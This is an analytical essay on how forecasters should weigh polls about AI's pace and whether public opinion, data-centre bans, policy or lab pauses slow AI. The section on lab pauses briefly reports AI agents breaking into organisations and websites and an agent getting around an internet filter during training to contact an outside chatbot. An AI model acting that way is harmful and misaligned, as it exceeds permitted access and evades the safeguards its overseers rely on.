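The pace people find acceptable doesn't explain everything, though. Quinnipiac asked Americans to compare AI's pace with what they had expected, rather than with what they would accept, and 51% said it was moving faster. People who keep finding AI faster than they expected should raise their forecasts, but LEAP's public group hardly did. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, its average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.18 to 7.25 on a scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Superforecasters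 raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89.

The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because they come from different people, and AI could arrive earlier than expected without having a larger effect by 2040. If many of Quinnipiac's respondents were comparing AI with what they had imagined before ChatGPT, they had been surprised several years earlier and had no new reason to change a forecast they had made in 2025.

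## How much should a forecaster update on these polls?

A forecaster should usually update only a little. If she puts the chance that AI has sped up at 50%, learning that most Americans say it is developing too fast might move her to about 53%. She could move further if she learned that most people found AI faster than they expected, but she should move less if she has already looked at benchmark scores and figures on AI use.

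### When is a common belief evidence?

Kelly (2011), in *Consensus Gentium*, gives the example of someone who thinks the recycling truck comes tomorrow, then sees that all his neighbours have put their bins out today. He should change his mind. Kelly's subject is whether widespread belief in God is evidence that God exists, but much of his argument applies to any common belief. Other people have seen things we haven't, and if they are fairly good at drawing conclusions, their beliefs are indirect evidence of what they saw.

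We can have reason to update even on the opinions of people who know less than we do. Kelly imagines two people estimating the share of black marbles in an urn, one after watching ten draws and the other after watching the next six. Suppose the first person saw seven black marbles (70%) and the second saw two (33%). The first has better evidence, but once she learns what the second saw, her best estimate is 9 out of 16, or 56%.

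The best argument for listening to the public about AI is that millions of people have each seen a small sample of what it does, including in workplaces the forecaster has never visited. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), daily use of AI for work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025, and the share who never used it for work fell from 58% to 45%.

Insiders know much more about the newest models, but they have reasons to slant what they say. An executive raising money gains if investors think AI is advancing quickly, and one fighting a new law may gain if legislators think it isn't. Most poll respondents have no such stake. Experts have also made large errors, such as giving AI less than a 10% chance of the maths olympiad result it achieved in 2025, so their disagreement with the public isn't enough reason to dismiss the public's view.

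People who say they know a lot about AI worry about it too. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal were very concerned about AI, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But respondents rated their own knowledge, and someone can be concerned about AI without having noticed how fast it is improving.

Kelly argues that a common belief supports a claim only if the claim's truth is part of the best explanation for why people believe it. If ten people work out a sum separately and all get 138, the best explanation is probably that the answer is 138. If nine of them copied from the tenth, we can explain the agreement without supposing that the tenth was right, and the ten answers are no stronger evidence than one.

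A plausible rival explanation weakens the evidence even if nobody has shown that it is correct. Several could explain why 64% of respondents told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast, including fear for jobs, distrust of AI companies and news of AI agents breaking into websites. Any of these could produce a majority who say this, even in a year when AI progressed at its usual rate.

### Condorcet's jury

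The mathematical argument for trusting a crowd dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet studied majority votes on questions with two possible answers. He assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that one voter being right doesn't make any other voter more or less likely to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that, under those conditions, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows.

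If each of the 2,140 people in AP-NORC's sample had a 52% chance of being right, and their errors were independent, a majority of them would be right about 97% of the time because their errors would mostly cancel out.

The theorem covers only questions with a correct answer, so it doesn't apply to the too-fast question. Someone who would be content with slower progress isn't mistaken when she says "too fast". The surprise question has a similar problem. Quinnipiac's respondents compared AI with their own expectations, so the 51% who said "faster" and the 38% who said "about as fast" could all have been right.

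A pollster who wanted the public to judge AI's pace would have to ask something like "Did AI improve more in the past 12 months than in the 12 months before?" People might well do worse than chance on that question. In many years when crime was falling, most Americans told Gallup it was rising, and 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents said they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI. If each of 2,140 people had a 48% chance of being right, the majority would be wrong about 97% of the time, and a larger sample would make a wrong majority even more likely.

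### What shared news does to a sample

Even if people were better than chance, their judgments wouldn't be independent. Two voters who never meet can still make the same mistake because they heard the same report. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this is normal in a courtroom, where all the jurors hear the same witnesses. Adding jurors makes the verdict a better guide to what the testimony suggests, but if a convincing witness is lying, even a thousand jurors will probably reach the wrong verdict.

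Americans who answer a poll about AI have mostly heard about it from the same few sources. The Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times mentions that even the leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown by the time of AP-NORC's poll. If a respondent says "too fast" because she heard one of those leaders say so, she is repeating that leader's judgment, and a forecaster who has already heard it learns nothing more from her answer.

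We can work out how much this matters. Suppose each of n people estimates AI's speed, each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one person's error tells us nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that everyone makes exactly the same error. The variance of the average error is then

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

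With independent errors it would be just σ²/n. The correlated group is therefore only as informative as a smaller group of independent people, whose number is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For 2,140 people and a correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size is 2,140/107.95, or about 20. Nobody would notice such a small correlation by comparing two people's answers, but the sample contains more than two million pairs of people, and their shared errors don't cancel out. Interviewing more people hardly helps, because the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ as n grows. With the same correlation, even a poll of every adult in the country would be worth only 20 independent judgements.

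The correlation of 0.05 is an illustration. The sample would be worth about 96 people if the correlation were 0.01, five if it were 0.2, and one if it were 1, as in Kelly's copied sum.

If each person independently had a 52% chance of being right, the majority of a jury of 21 would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 97% for a jury of 2,140.

Pollsters also publish figures that reflect an effective sample size, but for a different purpose. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that weighting its summer 2026 sample of 1,320 people increased the variance of its results by a factor of 1.67, which makes the sample about as precise as a simple random sample of 790. The 790 describes how well the sample represents American opinion. It doesn't fall when respondents rely on the same news, because a poll can precisely measure a mistaken view that many people share.

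Ladha (1992) showed that Condorcet's conclusion about very large groups still holds when votes are correlated, if the average correlation is small enough. But a pollster can't reduce this correlation by interviewing more people who follow the same news. Kaniovski (2008) found that when votes are positively correlated, adding members to a jury can make it less reliable until it reaches a certain size, after which more members help.

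### Could pollsters find the people who know?

A few respondents may know a lot about AI's recent progress, but a majority vote hides their answers. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find those answers. People give their own answer and predict how many others will give each answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

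One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly said yes, and expected almost everyone to agree. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected to be outnumbered. Since both groups expected a lot of people to say yes, the actual share who did was lower than the average prediction. The correct answer, "no", was therefore the surprisingly popular one.

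Across 490 questions, this method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was largest for questions about state capitals, at 48%, and was 14% for general knowledge.

Prelec and colleagues also found that a majority vote can be less accurate than the average voter. They asked art professionals to guess the price range of paintings. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, so each leaned towards a low price, and the vote counted that shared knowledge once per person. For a work priced at $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing it above $30,000, but the majority was right only 10% of the time. Polls about AI could have a similar problem if most people assume that technology is always speeding up.

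To use the method, a pollster would need to ask a question with a right answer, such as the one about the past 12 months, and then ask "What percentage of people do you think will say yes?" If 60% said that AI had sped up but the average prediction was 75%, the surprisingly popular answer would be that it hadn't. The method wouldn't work for "Is AI developing too fast?", because it would only show whether people misjudge each other's opinions.

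The method also needs some respondents who have good evidence and realise that others lack it. A national sample may include enough such people for a question about public models, but almost nobody in it has seen the unreleased ones. Prelec and colleagues point out that when the available evidence is incomplete or misleading, the answer that best fits it may be wrong. On a political topic, respondents might also give dishonest predictions to help their side, so the researchers recommend a scoring system that rewards honesty.

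### Two worked updates

Most pollsters publish only people's own answers, so a forecaster has to decide what those are worth. The standard tool is Bayes' theorem, which Meierding applied to the argument that common belief in God is evidence for God's existence. In terms of odds, it is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A forecaster might start at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, on the claim that AI progress over the past year exceeded its earlier trend. She then has to estimate how probable the poll result would be if the claim were true and how probable it would be if the claim were false. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has the long record of polls needed to measure them.

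If AI did exceed its trend, a majority saying "too fast" seems almost certain, so the forecaster might put the probability of such a majority at 0.95. But it is also very likely if AI did not exceed its trend. In July 2023, well before the acceleration of 2024, Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) found that 62% of people were mostly or somewhat concerned about AI and 21% were excited. It also found the large majority for slowing down development. Europeans, too, have been telling pollsters since the 1990s that science changes life too fast. She might therefore put the probability of a "too fast" majority without above-trend progress at 0.85. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.85, or 1.12, which raises her probability that AI exceeded its trend from 50% to 53%.

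When people say AI is moving faster than they expected, their answer depends more on its actual speed than when they say it is moving too fast, because it doesn't depend on how much speed they will tolerate. But a majority can still give this answer without any acceleration. If the probability of such a majority is 0.70 with acceleration and 0.45 without it, the likelihood ratio is 1.56, and the forecaster moves from 50% to 61%.

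That 61% probability is right for a forecaster who hears only that "most people" found AI faster than expected. Quinnipiac's figure was 51%, with a margin of error of 3.3 points, and a result so close to half may be weaker evidence. Suppose she expects the share to average 55% in years when AI exceeds its trend and 49% in other years, with a standard deviation of 10 points in both cases. The chances of a majority are then 0.69 and 0.46, close to the earlier estimates. But 51% is nearer to 49% than to 55%, so the likelihood ratio for that exact result is 0.94, and her probability should fall slightly below 50%. A result of 65% would have a ratio of about 2.2 and raise her probability to 69%.

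### What would make a poll strong evidence?

The table shows how the answer changes with the inputs, always starting from 50%.

| Poll result | Probability if progress exceeded its trend | Probability if it did not | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people say "too fast" | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 53% |
| The same result, if it were certain whenever progress exceeded its trend | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.18 | 54% |
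| Most people say "faster than expected" | 0.70 | 0.45 | 1.56 | 61% |
| Most people do *not* say "too fast" | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 25% |
| A result that would be rare without faster progress | 0.40 | 0.08 | 5 | 83% |

A majority saying AI is moving too fast can't be strong evidence of faster progress if that majority would probably exist anyway. Even if faster progress were certain to produce one, the forecaster would get only to 54%. The result in the bottom row is less than half as likely as that majority when progress is faster, but it moves her far more because it would be so unusual otherwise. To get from 50% to 80%, she needs a likelihood ratio of 4, meaning a result four times as likely when AI speeds up as when it doesn't. If a result has a 70% chance of occurring when AI speeds up, it must have no more than about an 18% chance when AI doesn't.

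A poll in which most people did not say AI was moving too fast would be more informative than one in which most did. With these inputs, it should lower the forecaster's probability of a speedup from 50% to 25%, because that result would be unlikely either way but even less likely if AI had sped up.

After the first poll, further polls with the same result should barely move a forecaster. Five of the 2026 polls found a majority saying that AI was moving too fast, but they aren't independent. The reasons that make one such majority likely in an ordinary year, such as distrust of AI companies, make the next one likely too. After seeing the first poll, she should therefore expect a majority in the second whether or not AI sped up. If she treated all five as independent and multiplied her odds by 1.12 for each, she would reach 64%, which is too high.

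### What if she already has the data?

So far the forecaster has had only the poll, but in practice she can also look up benchmark scores, which changes how much she should update on the poll. She is like the woman in the windowless office who sees a colleague come in with an umbrella. Once the woman has gone to a window and looked at the sky, she learns nothing more about the rain from the umbrella, because it was evidence only of something she can now see directly.

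A poll is screened off when, given what the forecaster already knows, its result is equally probable whether her claim is true or false, which makes the likelihood ratio 1. If she claims that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose faster than its trend, she can check the index, and the poll becomes irrelevant. If she makes a broader claim, such as that AI is improving at ordinary office work faster than before, the index doesn't settle it and a poll could still add some evidence.

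A forecaster should not use a poll's full likelihood ratio if the poll partly reflects evidence she has already counted. Suppose benchmark and adoption data have taken her from 50% to 80%. If she then multiplies her odds by 1.56, the likelihood ratio from the surprise question, she reaches 86%. But people may have been surprised by the same products and test results that moved her to 80%. If the remaining ratio is 1.05, she should end at 81%.

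John Stuart Mill called other people's opinions "second-hand evidence" and thought they were worth little to anyone who could examine the reasons behind them. Kelly replies that we can misjudge evidence even when we have all of it, so it helps to know what others made of it. He is surely right, and a forecaster who has read METR's results should care how other people who studied them reacted. But few adults in a national poll have studied those results, so Kelly's reply gives her a reason to consult other forecasters but little reason to consult the public.

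Polls are more useful where people have seen something that the other data leave out. AI use at work is the best example. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, but a firm may not know that an employee drafts reports with a chatbot on her own phone. The firm might then honestly answer no, even though the employee could tell a pollster that she uses AI for work.

Polls of this kind can also show changes in AI use that benchmarks can't. Annenberg asked a panel how often they had used AI in the past month. The share who said "almost every day" fell from 22% in February and March 2026 to 16% in June and July, while the share who said "never" rose from 16% to 21%. The drop in daily use is larger than chance would usually produce, though it may only reflect summer holidays, when students and teachers have less use for a chatbot. A forecaster of AI deployment should still want to know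 about it.

A forecaster can measure some things, such as how disrupted people feel, only by asking them. In March 2026, 21% of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI affected their daily lives a lot, 29% said some, 30% only a little and 17% not at all. She shouldn't treat fear of disruption as felt disruption, though. The share of workers concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30% in a year, and some of them may simply have read more about layoffs.

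### How to use the next poll

Suppose AP-NORC repeats its question in September 2027 and the share saying "too fast" rises from 64% to 74%. What should a forecaster do?

A forecaster should first find the exact question and answer options, because headlines often report them imprecisely. Recording this result as "74% think AI is speeding up" would be a mistake.

She should then compare the 64% with earlier results from the same question and the same kind of sample. If both polls have margins of error of 2.9 points, the margin for the change is about 4.1 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a rise of 10 points. A change like this is more informative than another majority, because the 64% already includes the effect of whatever makes people uneasy about AI every year.

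Re-interviewing the same people is better still. Annenberg re-interviewed 93% of its spring panel in the summer of 2026 and found that opposition to new data centres in people's own area had risen by about 12 points. Comparing the two full samples gave a 95% range of 7 to 17 points for that rise. Comparing each person's two answers narrowed the range to 9 to 16 points, because differences between people no longer added to the uncertainty.

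Next she should ask what the answers could be evidence of. The jump in opposition was apparently about data centres, and someone who took it as growing alarm at AI itself would have been wrong. Over the same four months, the share of Annenberg's respondents who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change that could easily be due to chance. For AI at work, she should look for questions about the respondent's own job or team, which can get very different answers from questions about jobs in general. In Quinnipiac's poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities overall, but only 30% of workers were concerned about their own job.

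Before using the 74%, a forecaster should write down how likely a rise of that size would be if AI had sped up and if it hadn't, ideally before AP-NORC publishes the result. Otherwise, she could easily decide afterwards that the rise could only have meant one thing. If her estimates are 20% and 10%, the likelihood ratio is 2, and with no other information she should raise her probability that AI has sped up from 50% to 67%.

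But the forecaster probably has other information. She should consider what might have caused the rise and exclude anything she has already counted, such as a famous new model or a record benchmark score. She should also treat other polls from the same month as largely the same evidence. If she is forecasting capability and has followed the benchmarks all year, the poll may add almost nothing, and she should keep her estimate where it was. If she is forecasting AI use at work, she would do better to look at what people say elsewhere in the poll about how they use it.

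## Can public attitudes change how fast AI develops?

If most people in a poll say AI is moving too fast, that is weak evidence that it has been moving fast. It is also a reason to expect AI to slow down, if the public has some way of slowing it. The same poll could therefore raise or lower a forecast of AI's pace next year.

People's reasons for saying AI is moving too fast matter when we treat their opinions as evidence of its past speed, but hardly at all when we ask how those opinions might affect its future speed. If someone says "too fast" only because she fears for her job, her opinion is weak evidence of how fast AI has moved. But if that fear leads her to vote for a ban on data centres, she may slow AI as much as a voter who has studied its progress closely.

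In 2026 public attitudes clearly affected where American companies could build data centres. There is much less evidence that they slowed AI itself.

### Blocking data centres

Companies train and run AI in data centres, so residents who block enough of them could limit the computing power available. In YouGov's late May 2026 poll, 60% of Americans opposed building data centres in their community and 24% were in favour. Quinnipiac University's March poll, which asked specifically about an AI data centre, found 65% against and 24% in favour.

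Quinnipiac offered opponents three possible reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Dislike of AI wasn't on the list, so the poll can't show how many also had that reason. Some probably did. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI did more harm than good tended to oppose a local data centre, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one.

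On 3 November 2026, voters in about ten states voted on local data centre measures. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 measures, while Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counted 45. On either count, the side that wanted restrictions lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where the measure would have required the local government to hold public hearings before approving large industrial projects.

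Ohio had about half of the measures. Eleven were bans, which passed with an average of about 73% of the vote, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*. Voters in Piqua also removed three city commissioners who had approved a data centre for Meta, as WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports. Politicians in towns without a ban may think about those removals before they approve a data centre.

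These results make the country look more united than it is, because measures reach the ballot where opponents have organised. The national polls are a better guide to opinion, but the local votes do more to stop construction.

Even so, the votes came too late to stop many projects. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that companies have more than 200 projects planned or under construction in the state, and that those with permits will largely go ahead. Ohio had 125 local moratoriums before the election (Rogelberg, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*, 2026). The threat of more bans could temporarily speed up some construction, since developers who expect a ban have a reason to get permits quickly.

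Texas shows that an announced pause on data centre permits may not stop all of them. Governor Greg Abbott had wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he said it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that the campaign group Public Citizen found the state still issuing some, after which Texas shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium on construction.

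How much could all this slow AI? Suppose local bans stopped 10% of the AI computing capacity that companies would otherwise add each quarter, and nobody built it elsewhere. The amount added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so companies would reach any given level later by

ln(1/0.9)/ln(2.5) ≈ 0.115 years,

or about six weeks. If bans stopped half of it, the delay would be about nine months. As long as the blocked share stayed the same, companies would stay six weeks or nine months behind instead of falling further behind each year. To reduce the growth rate for long, opponents would have to block a larger share every year.

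Companies can also build data centres elsewhere. In *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation, mentions a $15 billion expansion of Google's data centres in Malaysia. It gives no evidence that Google chose Malaysia because of American voters. A ban in Piqua may help residents a lot while having almost no effect on the world's supply of computing power.

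### Does policy follow opinion?

Legislators could slow AI more directly, for instance by limiting the size of training runs. Political scientists have long studied whether legislators tend to do what the public wants.

*Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) used repeated survey questions to identify 357 significant changes in American public opinion between 1935 and 1979. By a year after each change, policy had moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of cases and in the opposite direction in 22%. In most of the others, it hadn't moved. When policy did change, it matched the direction of opinion about two-thirds of the time, and more often when the change in opinion was large or the issue was prominent.

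If opinion had no influence, we might expect policy to move in the direction the public wanted about half the time, so two-thirds is a real but modest difference. Some of that difference could also come from events, such as a war, that change the views of voters and legislators together. Page and Shapiro studied changes in opinion, whereas the polls on AI mostly show a majority that already existed. Legislators have ignored that majority for three years, so it doesn't give them a new reason to act.

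*The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (Burstein, 2003), a review of 30 studies, found that opinion had affected policy in about three-quarters of the tests in those studies. The effect was stronger on issues that people cared about. Researchers also tend to study such issues, so the figure may be too high for policy in general.

Gilens and Page reached a much bleaker conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). For 1,779 policy changes proposed from 1981 to 2002, they compared the preferences of middle-income people, high-income people and interest groups. Once they accounted for the other two groups, middle-income people's preferences had almost no effect on policy. Even proposals with 80% public support became policy only about 43% of the time.

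Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) replied in *When Do the Rich Win?* that middle-income and wealthy Americans agreed on about 90% of these proposals. On the rest, the wealthy got their way 53% of the time. Because the two groups disagreed so rarely, it is hard to tell which one has influence.

Higher- and lower-income Americans may disagree more about AI. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 52% of people with household incomes above $200,000 were very or somewhat excited about AI, compared with 29% of those below $50,000. If Gilens and Page are right, the people with the most influence over AI policy are among the least likely to want a slowdown. Wealthy AI companies also have lobbyists.

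Wlezien's 1995 thermostat model suggests how public opinion might respond to a law that slowed AI. In the model, people compare the policy they get with the policy they want. Wlezien found that when Congress raised spending on defence or social programmes, fewer people wanted further increases, much as a thermostat turns off the heating once a room is warm. Similarly, a law that slowed AI should reduce the share of people saying "too fast", and with it the pressure for more laws. If that share fell from 64% to 50% after the law passed, forecasters shouldn't conclude that people had come to like fast AI.

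The thermostatic model of public opinion works only if people notice what a policy does. Voters can look up the defence budget, or at least hear arguments about it. Few could tell whether an AI law had slowed any laboratory, so a law that did very little might satisfy them.

### How much do people care?

A legislator can safely ignore a majority's view on an issue if the people who hold it choose candidates based on other issues. The issue's salience, meaning how much it is on people's minds, therefore matters as well as which side most people take.

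Gallup measures salience by asking, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" It offers no list, and people can give more than one answer. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has a category for the advancement of computers and technology, which presumably includes most answers about AI. In September 2026, 64% of people told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, while 1% of Gallup's respondents gave an answer in this category. Thirty percent named the government or poor leadership, and 13% named the cost of living.

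| Month of 2026 | Share naming computers or technology |
|---|---|
| January, February, March | Below 0.5% each month |
| April | 1% |
| May, June, July | Below 0.5% each month |
| August, September | 1% each month |

The January and February figures come from Gallup (2026), which interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone for its July poll. In that sample, 1% is about 12 people and 0.4% is about five. The rise after the summer's break-ins by AI agents was tiny and could easily be due to chance.

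Other questions make AI look far more important. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of midterm voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin. But the Cato Institute notes that in a New York Times/Siena poll in October, fewer than 1% considered AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote. These results are compatible because a voter asked about data centres can sincerely call them a major factor even if she wouldn't have thought of them herself and cares more about prices.

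Gallup also asked registered voters in October how important each of 11 issues was. AI and data centres ranked tenth, according to Cato. Climate change ranked last, but 29% of voters still called it extremely important, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*. If Gallup ranked the issues by the share of voters who called them extremely important, AI and data centres got at least 29% too. That is enough people to matter in a close election, even though hardly any of them would name AI first.

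Voters' behaviour fits the lower estimates better. Most Republicans told CBS News that they opposed a new data centre in their area. They still mostly voted for Republican candidates, even though the Republican president supports building data centres.

### What forecasters expected

People who follow AI closely can overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it. A survey by AI Digest, which explains AI to a general audience, shows this unusually well because its 421 respondents made forecasts for the end of 2025 that researchers could check a year later. Epoch AI reports that AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its own newsletter. Almost three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

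The table gives their median forecasts. The first five rows are benchmarks. The starting values are from around the end of 2024, except the one for revenue, which is from August.

| What they forecast | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
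| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall. Two were almost exact, one was 7 points too high, and two were too low, by 13 and 20 points. Some forecasters had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, because evidence that a model is good at hacking invites scrutiny.

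They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting on its own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. It dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could score that forecast.

The revenue forecast had the largest error in dollars. It started from an outdated figure, when revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion. But even from the correct figure, the doubling or tripling that many forecasters expected within a year would have produced at most $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

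The forecasters overestimated, however, how much more often Americans would name technology as the top problem. They expected the share who did so to grow about fivefold, but it grew by about half. Some who gave much higher forecasts thought job losses and safety worries would make people pay attention. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, a research group that helped analyse the survey, expected a slower rise than most and did particularly well on this question, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

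If someone had correctly forecast the benchmark scores in 2025 and assumed that public alarm would keep up with them, they would therefore have overestimated the political pressure to slow AI. Gallup's figures for 2026 suggest that forecasters could have made the same mistake again, at least until September.

### After the midterms

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. Some politicians have called for AI hearings or restrictions, but a new law would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. Trump has said communities that reject data centres will become "backwards and poor", according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). A national law to slow AI is therefore unlikely while he is in office, unless he changes his mind or many Republicans vote against him.

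Some Republicans had already changed position before the election. The National's *Will Nabeela Syed’s data centre concerns propel her to the Illinois Senate?* (2026) reports that party leaders encouraged candidates in close races to promise that companies would build data centres only with local approval and would pay for their own power. In Michigan, the Republican candidate for the Senate, Mike Rogers, endorsed a state moratorium that his Democratic opponent already supported, but he lost.

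Some Republicans may have lost their seats because of data centres, but we can't tell from the results. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown attacked Senator Jon Husted as "the face of data centers" and beat him by about 5 points. But Democrats did well across the country, and voters cared most about the economy. Politicians may act on the data-centre explanation even if it is wrong, because a senator who believes Husted lost because of data centres has a reason to change her vote.

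States are more likely to act soon. Illinois has paused tax incentives for new data centres, and Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, has proposed a conditional moratorium. Campaigners in Ohio also want a vote in 2027 on a constitutional amendment against data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. But *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (Kasler, 2026) reports that November's record turnout has made it harder to get the amendment on the ballot. Ohio requires signatures equal to a tenth of the votes cast in the last election for governor, so the high turnout, which included voters opposed to data centres, raised the number of signatures the campaign needs.

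### Why did the laboratories pause?

AI companies slowed some of their work in 2026, while most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. If public opinion caused those slowdowns, it has already changed how fast AI develops.

The timing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's training pauses suggests that security incidents prompted them, rather than public attitudes. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of the training of its latest models, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks after its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

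In September another OpenAI agent got around an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training of its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to different incidents in which agents had probed U.S. government websites. Both explanations involve a security failure.

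Most Americans already said in February and May that AI was moving too fast. Because public opinion had changed little over those months, it can't explain by itself why companies paused in August and September and not in the spring.

Public hostility may still have made the pauses more likely. A company that has just had a security failure has more to lose from a second one if the public is already hostile and legislators are looking for a reason to act. To test this, researchers would need to compare similar incidents at companies facing a friendlier public, but there have been too few incidents to do so.

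AI companies' leaders could also influence public attitudes, since some respondents may have said "too fast" after hearing them call for a slowdown.

The White House did not respond to public opinion by slowing AI. Trump argued that a slowdown would help China, although 67% of adults in AP-NORC's September poll disapproved of how he was handling AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. On 29 September, the day after that poll ended, he and the heads of six companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It could reassure people, and so weaken public demand for a slowdown, without slowing any laboratory.

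None of the pauses had a visible effect on the measured pace. At 15 points a year, the Epoch Capabilities Index rises about 0.6 points in two weeks, much less than the 3 points by which Epoch revised one model's score. November's record score was at the top of the range Epoch expected. A delayed training run could still affect models that come out in 2027.

### Customers and employers

People can also slow AI by not using it, but so far their use has grown even as their opinion of it has worsened. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of people using AI to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%, and the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%, according to Quinnipiac University. Over the same period, more people came to expect harm from AI in their daily lives. Only 21% trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time, about the same as a year earlier.

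Use might have grown even faster if people had liked AI more. But many workers don't choose their employer's software, and someone who disapproves of chatbots may still want help with a spreadsheet. The AI companies' revenue, which helps pay for new chips and data centres, grew almost fivefold in 2025 despite the public's doubts.

Attitudes probably have more effect where AI would replace a person whom customers or staff want to keep. In a Quinnipiac poll, 81% of people said they would want both a human and AI to read their medical scans even if the AI had proved more accurate than humans, and 3% would want AI alone. In the same poll, 80% were unwilling to have an AI program as their direct supervisor. A hospital could buy the best available system and still keep all its radiologists, so deployment would rise with little effect on jobs.

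### Putting opinion into a forecast

To include these effects in a forecast, a forecaster can estimate AI's growth with and without some political event, then weight each estimate by its probability. Suppose the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise by 15 points next year without a binding law to slow AI, and by 8 points with one. If p is the probability of such a law, then

expected growth = 15(1 − p) + 8p = 15 − 7p.

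As an illustration, if there is a 5% chance of a law that would almost halve AI's growth, expected growth is 14.65 points. If the chance doubles to 10%, expected growth falls only to 14.3 points, because the law would still probably not pass. Even a big change in the politics may therefore hardly affect the average forecast.

The effect would be even smaller if the law started halfway through the year. Growth that year would then be about 11.5 points instead of 8, and doubling the chance of a law from 5% to 10% would lower expected growth by less than 0.2 points. Companies might also hurry to finish large training runs before the law applied.

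The same poll can change both the forecaster's estimate of growth without a law and the chance of a law. Suppose growth without a law could be either 13 or 17 points, and the forecaster starts out thinking these equally likely, for an average of 15. A poll then finds that most people think AI is moving too fast. As evidence about AI's past speed, the poll might raise the chance of the faster rate from 50% to 53%, which would raise average growth without a law to 15.12. If the poll also raised the chance of a law from 5% to 6%, expected growth would rise from 14.65 to 14.69. If it raised that chance to 10% instead, expected growth would fall to 14.41.

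Another poll with 64% saying "too fast" shouldn't double anyone's estimate of the chance of a law, because legislators already know about that majority. A jump in Gallup's figure from 1% to 10% would be a much better reason to double it, and so would an announcement by a group of Republican senators that they would vote to override a veto.

A forecaster should also give the two scenarios separately, since an average of 14.3 points describes neither. An electricity company deciding whether to build a power station for data centres needs to know that growth will probably be about 15 points, with a one in ten chance that it will be nearer 8.

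## What do policymakers gain and lose by giving the polls weight?

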